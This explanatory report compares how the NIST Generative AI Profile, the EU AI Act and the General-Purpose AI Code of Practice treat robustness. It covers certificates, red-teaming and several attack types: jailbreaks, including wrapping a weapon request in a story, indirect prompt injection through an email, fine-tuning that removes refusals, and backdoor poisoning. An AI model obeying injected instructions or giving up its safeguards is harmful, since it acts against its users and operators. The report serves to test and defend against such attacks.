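# How the NIST Generative AI Profile, the EU AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treat robustness

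## What does robustness mean for a neural network, and what are the three documents?

Robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings differ from what its developers planned for. The difference may be accidental, such as fog in front of a car's camera, or caused by an attacker, such as a spammer who rewords an email to get it past a filter. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers tune the weights on a collection of examples until the function gives useful outputs, but this doesn't guarantee useful outputs for inputs outside the collection.

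For years most research on robustness dealt with classifiers, networks that take an input such as a photograph and return one label from a fixed list. A classifier was considered robust if its label stayed the same when the input changed by a limited amount, and for some networks researchers can prove that it does. This definition is a poor fit for generative models, which produce text, images or code in reply to open-ended requests. Three documents now shape how developers of generative models deal with robustness: the Generative AI Profile (the Profile) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Union's AI Act (the Act), and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which accompanies the Act. All three rely on deliberate attempts to make a model fail, procedures for incidents and written records of safeguards, and none requires a mathematical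 proof.

### The formal definition

The modern problem dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made image classifiers mislabel pictures by changing them in ways a person can hardly see. They found the changes by searching for whatever raised the network's error most. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the problem was not specific to one training run. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples, and they are still a problem, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows.

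Let f be a classifier, x an input and ε (epsilon) a small positive number. The classifier has perturbation robustness at x, up to distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Under the maximum norm, that size is the largest change to any single coordinate, so for an image, ε limits how much each pixel value can change. A common limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The definition covers every change of size up to ε, so a thousand failed attacks don't establish robustness, because the next one might work. Establishing it requires a proof that no attack within ε can succeed. Such a proof is called a certificate, and it holds for one model, one input and one distance.

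A small case shows how a certificate works. Take a classifier with two input numbers and the weights (2, −1). It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. For the input (1, 0.5) the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the answer is "yes". Now let an attacker change each number by at most ε. To push the score down, the attacker lowers the first number, whose weight is positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative, both by the full ε. The score becomes

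2(1 − ε) − (0.5 + ε) = 1.5 − 3ε.

No other permitted change lowers the score more, because changing a coordinate can lower the score by at most ε times the size of its weight. The score therefore stays positive, and the "yes" is certified, for every ε below 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can reach the input (0.5, 1), which scores exactly zero. At ε = 0.6 the attacker can reach (0.4, 1.1), which scores −0.3, and the answer flips.

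The 3 in this sum is |2| + |−1|. In general, the guaranteed score is the original score minus ε times the "dual norm" of the weights, which depends on how the change to the input is measured. If we use straight-line distance instead of the maximum norm, the dual norm of (2, −1) is √5, about 2.24, and the certificate for the same classifier holds for changes up to about 0.67. A robustness claim is therefore incomplete unless it states the distance measure.

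Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the same arithmetic to explain why tiny changes do so much harm. The change to each input is limited, but the effects on the score add up across all the inputs. The score of a linear model with 10,000 inputs and weights of size 0.1 can move by 10 when no input moves by more than 0.01. This explanation has not held up well for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports marked non-linear behaviour even very close to an input, and more of it in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The linear case should be used only to illustrate what a certificate is.

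Certifying a deep network takes more work. In the method that *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) builds on, a program replaces the network's non-linear steps with linear upper and lower bounds, carries these back layer by layer to the input, and then subtracts ε times the dual norm, as above. With several possible labels, the program does this for the margin between the correct label and each other label, and the certificate holds if every margin stays above zero. Because the bounds are cautious, a margin below zero may result from a real weakness or only from loose bounds. *DualApp* (2022) therefore treats the largest ε that a method can certify as a measure of both the network's robustness and the method's precision.

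*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks and defences (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists three drawbacks of formal verification: it takes a lot of computation, scales poorly and supports only some of the operations that networks use. Randomised smoothing, an alternative, adds random noise to the input many times and returns the network's most frequent answer. It scales to large image datasets, but it reduces accuracy and certifies only some of the test inputs. Perturbation robustness was clearly defined, but researchers mostly failed to achieve it, even for image classifiers.

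### What the ISO/IEC documents standardise

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) turned this research into guidance for engineers, in a series with the number 24029. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report, which gives background and sets no requirements. It sorts the available methods into three groups:

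- Statistical methods test a network on data and express the result with a level of confidence.
- Formal methods prove a property over a whole set of inputs.
- Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, as in a field trial with a restricted group of users.

The report also lays out a workflow in which engineers state the robustness goal and the metric, plan and run the tests, analyse and interpret the results, and then decide whether the network has met the goal. If it has not, they go back to an earlier step. ISO/IEC wrote that defences against adversarial examples help only "to a certain degree". The European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in December 2023, as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

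Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full international standard and covers only formal methods. An engineer describes the network and the requirement mathematically, then runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The standard calls perturbation robustness "stability". It separates local properties, which concern one sample input, from global properties, which hold over all possible inputs. Its example of a local property is that a photograph of a car must keep the label "car" under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Proving this for one photograph does not guarantee it for others. Global properties are practical mainly where each input has a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

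ISO/IEC does not limit the types of network its standard covers, though it acknowledges that formal methods can have trouble with scale. The definitions include the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the standard covers language models in principle. In practice, two conditions exclude them. The engineer must describe the permitted inputs by bounded attributes, and the standard gives the set of all valid English sentences as an example of an unbounded set. The engineer must also know beforehand what output to expect. ISO/IEC therefore recommends stability tests for decisions such as classification and identification. A third part of the standard, on statistical methods, is still being drafted.

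### The wider definition in NIST's framework

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) calls a system robust if it can "maintain its level of performance" when circumstances vary, a definition NIST took from an ISO/IEC vocabulary. The definition does not specify how far inputs may vary or require the system to perform well on every input within that range. NIST treats "generalizability" as a synonym for robustness and extends the goal to unanticipated uses. It adds that a system in an unexpected setting should behave in ways that keep potential harm to people low. By that measure, a self-driving car that slows down in thick fog is behaving robustly, although its output has changed.

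The framework lists robustness under "valid and reliable", but it puts attacks, including adversarial examples, tampering with training data and model theft, under "secure and resilient". The two categories overlap, since NIST says that resilience is related to robustness and covers adversarial use. NIST is now revising the framework.

Other publications also use the term in different ways. Vassilev and colleagues, also writing for NIST, say that the ability to withstand attacks is commonly called "robustness", which is close to what the framework files under security. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats resistance to the worst attack in a stated family and how little the output shifts when the input changes slightly as separate quantities. For example, a chatbot may refuse a hundred paraphrases of a forbidden request in the same way but comply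 with one carefully built prompt, and a developer who reported only the paraphrase results could truthfully call it robust.

### Why the formal definition fits language models badly

Small changes to an image's pixel values nearly always leave its subject the same. In text, deleting the single word "not" from a question should change the answer, while a good paraphrase may replace every word and should leave the answer the same. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that blocks the plain word responds to the drawn one, even though the two prompts mean the same thing. A cap on sentence length, which the ISO/IEC standard would permit, makes the set of inputs finite but still too large to manage, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty words.

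Comparing outputs is also difficult. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different texts on two runs, and f(x′) = f(x) fails even when the prompt is unchanged. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* therefore treats the model's output as a probability distribution over texts and measures how far the distribution moves. This solves the mathematical problem but doesn't show whether the replies are acceptable, which is what developers care about. Two very different replies may both be fine, and a model that gave working bomb instructions in response to a request and every rewording of it would be perfectly stable. A tester can check the answer for a labelled photograph against its label. For free text, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers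 often have another language model judge the output, which also makes mistakes.

Attackers also have more freedom against a language model than against an image classifier. Rando and colleagues explain that limiting how far an attacker could change an image made sense because whether a label is wrong depends on the picture. An attacker who swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog achieves nothing by getting the label "dog", so the limit served as a proxy for whether the picture still looked like a cat. A recipe for a weapon is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so an attacker seeking one has no original input to stay close to. They can use role play, strings of gibberish, very long prompts and conversations that approach the subject over many turns.

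Rando and colleagues also consider objections to their position. One is that researchers could define limited problems for language models too, for example by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length, and that their mostly choosing not to may mean the field has moved on from toy problems to real security. Some researchers even argue that the new task is easier, because a language model need only avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier has to be right about each picture. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the model must never do and harder to check that it never does it. They partly agree with their critics about the toy problems. Robustness to small changes was necessary for security but never sufficient, and it was mainly useful for comparing methods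 and measuring progress. That seems right. Image classifiers had no working guarantee of security for language models to lose, but researchers did lose an agreed way to measure robustness. Anyone who wants a certificate for a language model must first restrict what the attacker can do.

### The vocabulary of attacks

Developers use safety mitigations, which are measures meant to prevent harmful behaviour or misuse of their models. Some involve training the model to decline certain requests. Others filter inputs and outputs, or limit who gets access and when. Many terms for attacks refer to ways of getting around these mitigations.

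A jailbreak is an input written to get past a model's safety mitigations and produce an output that the developer has tried to block. The attacker is normally the person typing it. A jailbreak is universal if it works across a class of forbidden requests. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because someone who finds one can use it for every request in the class and share it as text.

Prompt injection puts instructions in a model's input to make the model act against the wishes of its user or operator. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker hides them in a web page or document that the model will later process. For example, a company's assistant might summarise an incoming email that contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The user is the victim in this case. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the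 weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, since injected text can contain a jailbreak.

In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker changes the model's weights rather than the prompt, training the model further on examples chosen to remove or weaken its safety mitigations. This requires either weights that the developer has released for download or a service that lets customers adapt the model. Rando and colleagues note that such an attack would have been pointless against image classifiers, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can simply make it inaccurate. Retraining a language model gives the attacker answers that the original would have withheld, and the retrained model does not need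 to stay good at anything else. Filters on the developer's servers do not help against someone who has downloaded the weights.

Adversarial testing means trying such attacks on purpose, by hand or with software, to find weaknesses before someone else does. Red-teaming is adversarial testing run as a structured exercise, often with experts on the potential harm, such as biologists or security engineers. Testers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the forbidden behaviour.

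Red-teaming relies on people for a technical reason. Against an image classifier, software can compute how to nudge each pixel to raise the error, and these automated attacks beat human ones. Text can't be changed in such small steps, and Rando and colleagues observed in 2025 that attacks written by people still outdid automated methods at finding the worst cases. Red-teaming therefore took over the role that computed attacks had played in the study of classifiers. It did not replace certificates, because a red team that finds nothing has shown only that its own attempts failed, whereas a certificate covers every x′.

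### The three documents

The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the only one of the three that is binding law. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it sets rules for developers and deployers that depend on the level of risk. Most of these concern particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds more for those with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Article 15 explicitly requires robustness, but it covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models as such.

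NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), or the Profile, applies NIST's 2023 framework to generative AI. NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden and drew on a public working group. It describes twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods and help with chemical or biological weapons, and suggests actions to address them. The working group kept to governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. NIST included only risks for which evidence existed in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

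The Code describes practical ways for providers of general-purpose models to meet their duties under the Act. Of its three chapters, Safety and Security is the one that bears on robustness, and it applies only to the few providers whose models fall under Article 55. Independent experts prepared the Code with the involvement of many interested parties (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

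| Document | Author | Date | Legal force | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | NIST | July 2024 | Voluntary guidance | Organisations in any sector that design, develop, use or evaluate generative AI |
| The Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) | European Parliament and Council of the EU | In force since August 2024 | Binding law | Developers and deployers of AI; under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
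| The Code (Safety and Security chapter) | Independent experts, for the European Commission | July 2025 | Voluntary to sign; signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |

The Profile and the Code are both voluntary, but in different ways. The Profile itself creates no obligations. A provider that declines to sign the Code must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and demonstrate compliance some other way, which the European Commission expects to bring more paperwork and less legal certainty. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the 21 companies on the Commission's list of full signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

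## What does the NIST Generative AI Profile ask organisations to test?

The NIST Generative AI Profile lists twelve risks and suggests 212 actions for managing them. Most of the actions have little to do with robustness. For robustness, NIST recommends that organisations attack the system on purpose, check that its safeguards still work, and repeat both over time. NIST doesn't set a limit on how far inputs may vary or a success rate that a system must reach, so each organisation decides what counts as robust enough.

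### How NIST organised the actions

The actions follow the four functions of NIST's 2023 framework. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the setting in which people will use a system and what could go wrong there, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the results. The framework divides each function into numbered subcategories, and the Profile attaches actions to 49 of them. For example, MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action under Measure 2.7, the subcategory for security and resilience. Measure has the most actions (72), followed by Govern (58), Manage (43) and Map (39).

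NIST labels every action with the risks it addresses, so an organisation can pick out the actions relevant to a particular risk, but the labels are only a rough guide. A developer who filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons will find MS-2.6-007, on getting around safety measures, but not MS-2.7-007, the most detailed action on red-teaming. NIST labelled that action for information security, bias and dangerous content. Some broader recommendations to red-team do have the weapons label.

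NIST's working group chose content provenance as one of its four topics, which also explains why provenance appears in actions about security and testing. Content provenance means records of where a text or image came from, such as a watermark that marks it as AI-generated. Three of the nine actions under security and resilience are mainly about provenance, and one of those suggests surveying users on whether AI-generated content seems authentic to them. MS-4.2-001, which recommends adversarial testing "at a regular cadence", also singles out attempts to fool provenance tools.

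NIST doesn't expect any organisation to carry out all 212 actions. For example, a company that rents access to another firm's chatbot can't inspect the training data, so it would leave actions that require this to the developer.

### What the word "robust" refers to

"Robust" and "robustness" appear eleven times in the Profile's main text and Appendix A, and NIST applies them to very different things.

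| What NIST calls robust, or wants to be | Where | What the word means there |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | GV-1.2-002 | Safeguards keep working; policies should provide for checking this before and after release |
| Risk controls and mitigation plans | MG-1.3-002 | Much the same; red-teaming, field tests and user feedback are the suggested checks |
| The system, as shown by safety metrics | Heading of Measure 2.6 | Unspecified; NIST names no metric |
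| Independent evaluations | GV-3.2-001 | Thorough enough for the size of the risk |
| Testing processes | Appendix A | Thorough |
| A model trained on too much AI-generated data | Risk of bias and homogenisation | Unspecified; "model collapse" threatens it |
| Systems with faulty third-party parts | Value-chain risk | Unspecified; NIST mentions it alongside accuracy |
| Benchmarks | Value-chain risk | Results stay meaningful despite wrong labels in the test data |
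| Watermarks (two uses) | Appendix A | Durability |
| Version control | MS-2.8-003 | Reliable record-keeping |

The only definition of robustness is for watermarks. For generative models, the important entries are the first two in the table, where NIST applies the word to safeguards. A tester following GV-1.2-002 checks whether a chatbot's refusals and filters hold up when someone tries to get past them. This is a sensible thing to test in a system that has no single correct output, but it differs from perturbation robustness, which is whether the chatbot's answer stays the same when the question changes slightly. NIST doesn't say how strong an attacker the safeguards should withstand.

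The Profile sets no perturbation bound. Its closest equivalent to a perturbation test is a fairness action, MS-2.11-001, which recommends benchmarks such as Winogender Schemas, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. For example, in "The engineer told the client that she had finished the drawings", the pronoun refers to the engineer, and it still does if "she" is replaced with "he". If a model picks the engineer for "he" and the client for "she", its answer has changed because of a difference that shouldn't matter. Each pair tests the condition f(x′) = f(x) for those two inputs, so passing the benchmark shows only that the condition holds for the pairs on the list.

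NIST recognises that small changes in wording can change a model's output. Appendix A mentions this "prompt sensitivity" as a reason benchmark scores may not carry over to real use. But NIST treats it as a problem for measuring other things, and none of the 212 suggested actions is to measure prompt sensitivity across a model's ordinary tasks.

### The attacks and safeguards to test

MS-2.7-007 has the longest list of attacks. NIST recommends red-teaming to see how well a system resists three groups of them:

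- Abuse of the system to attack others, for example by having it write malicious code or more convincing phishing emails.
- Attacks specific to generative AI, with prompt injection as the example.
- Attacks on machine learning generally. These include adversarial examples and prompts, data poisoning (tampering with training data), membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data), model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and sponge examples (inputs designed to use up as much computing power as possible).

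NIST therefore mentions adversarial examples, the central problem of research on image classifiers, only as one item in a parenthesis. It recommends red-teaming for everything on the list and doesn't mention the formal methods in the ISO/IEC standard. In MS-2.3-004, it suggests a purpose-built testing environment such as Dioptra, its own software for testing AI systems. The length of the list is useful because it stops an organisation from treating a test for rude answers alone as a red-team exercise. But the red-teaming action doesn't specify how many attempts to make, how skilled the attackers should be or how much they should know about the system.

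Two actions under Map are more exploratory. MP-5.1-005 recommends adversarial role-play, red-teaming or chaos testing to find unforeseen failures. Chaos testing means deliberately breaking part of a system, such as its connection to a database, to see how the rest responds. MP-2.3-005 recommends plans for regular adversarial testing. A red team could start from these two actions and GV-3.2-005, which covers working out who might attack a system and how. MS-1.3-003 adds that the people who run such exercises should not be directly involved in developing the same model.

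NIST covers the circumvention of safety measures, including jailbreaking, in a single sentence, MS-2.6-007, which recommends regularly evaluating how vulnerable a system is to it. MS-2.6-006 recommends verifying that systems "properly handle" requests that could lead to extortion, cyberattacks or weapons creation. An organisation needs both tests, because a chatbot that refuses a plainly worded request for help making a weapon may still answer the same request when it is framed as part of a story. Neither action defines proper handling. A refusal would presumably count, and a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might too.

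Several actions deal with fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. MS-2.7-008 asks organisations to verify that fine-tuning "does not compromise safety and security controls". MG-3.1-003 extends this to models that an organisation connects to a collection of documents. MS-2.6-003 is weaker because it recommends re-evaluating a fine-tuned model's safety features when the risk exceeds what the organisation tolerates. The organisation would need to know the risk before deciding whether to check, so MS-2.7-008, which has no such condition, is the better one to follow. These actions suit a company that fine-tunes a model or buys a fine-tuned one. They are of little use against a stranger who downloads a model's weights and trains away its refusals, because that person has no reason to run the checks.

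Safeguards can also become inadequate when the system itself hasn't changed. MS-2.5-006 recommends reviewing them regularly, especially when people use the system in new circumstances, and re-examining why the organisation first judged the system safe to release. Suppose a company tests a chatbot as a writing aid for its staff and later lets it answer customers' emails. The filters are the same, but the company judged the chatbot safe on the assumption that only staff would send it text, and now strangers can too. MS-2.7-009 recommends similar checks on security measures. These reviews come closest to the framework's broad definition of robustness.

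### Who sets the pass mark

The Profile sets no numerical pass mark for any of these tests. GV-1.3-002 recommends that organisations establish "minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and use them in "go/no-go" decisions on release. The organisation chooses what to measure and where to set the threshold. GV-1.3-007 recommends a plan for halting development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable, and MG-2.4-004 recommends that the organisation write its own criteria for switching a system off.

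Suppose a bank and an insurer each test the same chatbot with the same 1,000 jailbreak attempts, and 20 succeed, an attack success rate of 2%. The bank, whose limit is 1%, does not release the chatbot, while the insurer, whose limit is 5%, does. Both have followed GV-1.3-002. A third company could drop the 20 successful attempts from its test set as unrealistic and report a rate of zero, and GV-1.3-002 would not rule this out.

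There are good reasons to leave the threshold open. The Profile is for organisations in every sector, and a 2% failure rate matters much less in a tool that writes birthday poems than in one that answers questions about drug doses. In 2024 NIST also described the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature, and a number chosen then might have given false confidence. Still, NIST could have let each organisation choose its own number and asked all of them to record how many attempts the testers made, how long they had and what access they had. Readers need those facts to compare two results. The Profile's closest action, MS-2.8-002, recommends documenting the instructions given to red-teamers. A customer who hears that a company follows the Profile can conclude that some testing probably took place, but learns very little about how robust the product is.

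### Four kinds of red team, and what NIST says they miss

In Appendix A, NIST uses "red-teaming" more broadly than security engineers usually do. The aim is to find flaws of any kind, including inaccurate and discriminatory outputs, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. NIST describes four ways to staff the exercise:

- **General public.** Ordinary people who might use the system try to make it misbehave, sometimes with instructions. NIST says this can work better with large groups.
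- **Expert.** Specialists in a field such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity do the testing.
- **Combination.** When specialists are hard to recruit, members of the public write prompts and experts check or improve them.
- **Human and AI.** A generative model works alongside people, which can cost less than using people alone. NIST adds that humans and AI may be good at bringing out different kinds of harm.

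The choice of testers affects what a test can find. Members of the public are likely to find failures that other users will also meet, but few of them could tell whether a chatbot's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, whereas a biologist could. NIST accepts that the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise, and it recommends analysing the results further before an organisation bases decisions on them. A red-team result is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the team.

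NIST warns that the methods available for testing before release may be inadequate, that organisations may apply them unsystematically, and that test conditions may not match real use. For example, a model's performance in video games or professional licensing exams does not guarantee valid or reliable performance in those fields. NIST adds that jailbreaking and prompt-engineering tests "may not systematically assess validity or reliability risks".

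That last caveat matters here because NIST's framework places robustness under "valid and reliable". A shop's chatbot could resist every jailbreak in a test and still quote the wrong refund policy whenever a customer misspells "receipt". The jailbreak test would miss this failure because it measures only resistance to attack, so an organisation that wants to know about both attacks and ordinary errors has to run separate tests.

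For ordinary failures, NIST suggests field tests, in which people use the system under conditions close to those of its release. With large groups of users, these tests can estimate how likely a harm is. NIST rightly makes no similar claim for red-teaming. Red-teamers look for failures, so their success rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user will encounter one. NIST also recommends evaluation in real-world scenarios to reveal problems that controlled tests may miss (MS-4.2-002). To keep organisations from reading too much into a test, it advises them not to extrapolate from narrow or anecdotal assessments (MS-2.5-001), and to keep track of risks they cannot measure and explain why they can't (MS-1.1-009).

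### The Profile's status in late 2026

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's account of the final text, traces the Profile's mandate to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order, number 14110, on 20 January 2025, but the Profile remains in place. The revocation did not change what organisations had to do, because the Profile was voluntary from the start.

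The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) then called on NIST to revise the framework on which it based the Profile by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The plan doesn't mention the Profile, but a similar edit would affect much of it, since its twelve risks include information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. Most of the security tests could stay the same, because prompt injection and fine-tuning have nothing to do with the three topics. The edit would probably remove NIST's suggestion that demographically diverse red teams can find flaws in the varied settings where people will use a system.

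NIST has been slow to make the change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists the revision among the agency's tasks under the Action Plan. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the Profile of July 2024 and described the framework as under revision. By then NIST had also begun another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure, and had released a concept note for it on 7 April. Organisations that use the Profile today are therefore working from a text written for the models of 2024, and NIST describes the framework's replacement only as "in progress".

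NIST now uses "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence". Its general topic page from 2017 now has the title *Super intelligence* (2017), and it still listed the risk management framework after an update on 30 September 2026. The new name doesn't mean that the guidance applies only to systems more capable than people.

### What later NIST work adds

NIST's catalogue of attacks and defences is the most directly useful resource for a red team. The Profile cites the January 2024 edition, which Vassilev and colleagues replaced in March 2025. According to Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), they added an overview of the stages in which generative models learn, a discussion of open problems and an index of attacks. They sort attacks on generative models into supply-chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt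 injection.

The catalogue is also much more detailed than the Profile. Where MS-2.7-007 has only the words "data poisoning", NIST (2025) separates four kinds of poisoning. Availability poisoning makes a model perform worse overall, while targeted poisoning causes errors on chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden trigger, and model poisoning tampers with the model itself. A test for one kind can easily miss another. For example, a model with a backdoor may do well on every ordinary benchmark because none of the questions contains the trigger.

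On 9 November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) describes its focus as attacks on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions such as sending emails or running code, and the draft has a separate index for these attacks. This fills a gap in the Profile, which explains how indirect prompt injection can steal data or run malicious code but mentions autonomous agents only once in its actions, in a long list of security threats in MS-2.7-001. A successful attack can also do more harm when the model is able to do more. For example, an injected instruction that would make a chatbot write something false could make an agent with access to a bank account send money. The draft offers a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides, so it will help organisations describe their tests, but it does not define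 what result is good enough.

NIST has also published a theoretical argument against relying on a single round of testing. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In the version Vassilev uses, any fixed procedure for checking statements leaves some true statement that it can't establish. Vassilev applies this to guardrails, which include cleaned training data, training and classifiers that steer the model, and programs around the model that enforce rules on its outputs or tool use. Treating guardrails as the checking procedure and adversarial prompts as the statements, Vassilev concludes that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

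NIST concludes that organisations should give up a "one and done" approach to security and keep monitoring and updating their systems. This strengthens the case for the Profile's recurring reviews, such as MS-2.5-006, over a single red-team exercise before release. The proof is less help in deciding how much testing to do, because it shows that a successful prompt exists but not how long an attacker would take to find it. The theorem still applies after the guardrails are updated, since the new set is fixed until the next update. The proof concerns robustness against all possible prompts, so it doesn't rule out guarantees against an attacker whose options are restricted.

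Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes another draft, the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and defending against attackers who use AI. Its main advantage is that a security team already using the framework can add AI systems to its existing routines. NIST opened the preliminary draft for comment until January 2026.

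NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released for comment on 24 November, concerns uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. Uplift affects how much a jailbreak matters. In the Profile, NIST relied on studies which had found that language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond an ordinary search engine. If that is still true of a model, a successful jailbreak on the subject would be embarrassing but add little danger, whereas if the model gives substantial help, even a low attack success rate could be unacceptable. An organisation setting its own threshold under GV-1.3-002 therefore needs an uplift study to find out how much help its model gives.

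## What does the EU AI Act require of general-purpose models, and where does its robustness rule apply?

The EU AI Act's robustness rule, Article 15, applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. It doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such. Providers of the most capable ones have duties under Article 55 instead. They must attack their own models to look for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. When a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, the system's provider must ensure that the finished system complies with Article 15.

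The Act treats a model as one component of a system. For example, a chatbot that combines a language model with a user interface, a search tool and a content filter is a system.

| | Article 15 | Article 55(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who must comply | Provider of the system | Provider of the model |
| Accidental errors | System must be "as resilient as possible" | No explicit duty |
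| Attacks | System must be resilient, with measures against poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate | Provider must carry out adversarial testing and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity |
| Numerical pass mark | None | None |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 |

### What Article 15 requires of high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, and Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and toys. The European Commission's examples include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

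The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(4) covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers may use redundancy, meaning backups or fail-safe plans. For example, a system that reads X-rays could pass a scan to a radiologist when the image arrives in an unfamiliar format.

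If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also control feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a lender's model rejects everyone from one postcode, the lender gets no evidence that some of them would have repaid. Retraining the model on the approved loans then reinforces the mistake.

Article 15(5) requires the provider to take measures, where appropriate, against tampering with the training data or pre-trained components, against adversarial examples, and against attacks that extract confidential information. It also lists "model flaws", which the Act doesn't define.

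The law therefore mentions adversarial examples explicitly, but Article 15 doesn't require perturbation robustness. It sets no distance ε and requires no proof, and a provider may detect suspicious inputs instead of making the system's answers stable. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The lack of a metric matters because different measures can rank the same systems differently. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that researchers often compare a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on altered data, and treat a smaller drop as greater robustness. Suppose one system falls from 95% to 85% and another from 80% to 75%. The second is more robust by this measure, although the first still gets more of the altered cases right. A provider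 could choose whichever measure makes its system look better, and Nolte and colleagues list this "robustness hacking" as a subject for future research. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) also finds the Act's robustness provisions too vague, and says nobody yet knows how much detail the technical standards will supply.

The required level of robustness is also hard to determine. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level, while Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues treat the stricter phrase as an explanation of the looser one, but other articles soften the stricter phrase. Providers must take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance robustness against the other requirements, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which need not be zero. Because the state of the art changes, they must also reassess the required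 level after release.

### The line between robustness and cybersecurity

Nolte and colleagues read the Act as treating accidents under robustness and deliberate acts under cybersecurity. On this reading, most of what machine learning researchers call adversarial robustness falls under cybersecurity in the Act.

If a hospital's classifier starts to miss tumours because a new X-ray machine produces slightly darker images, that is a robustness problem under Article 15(4). If an attacker darkens the old machine's images by the same amount, it is a cybersecurity problem under Article 15(5), even though the classifier receives the same inputs. A certificate would cover both cases if the change stays within ε, because its guarantee does not depend on who made the change or why.

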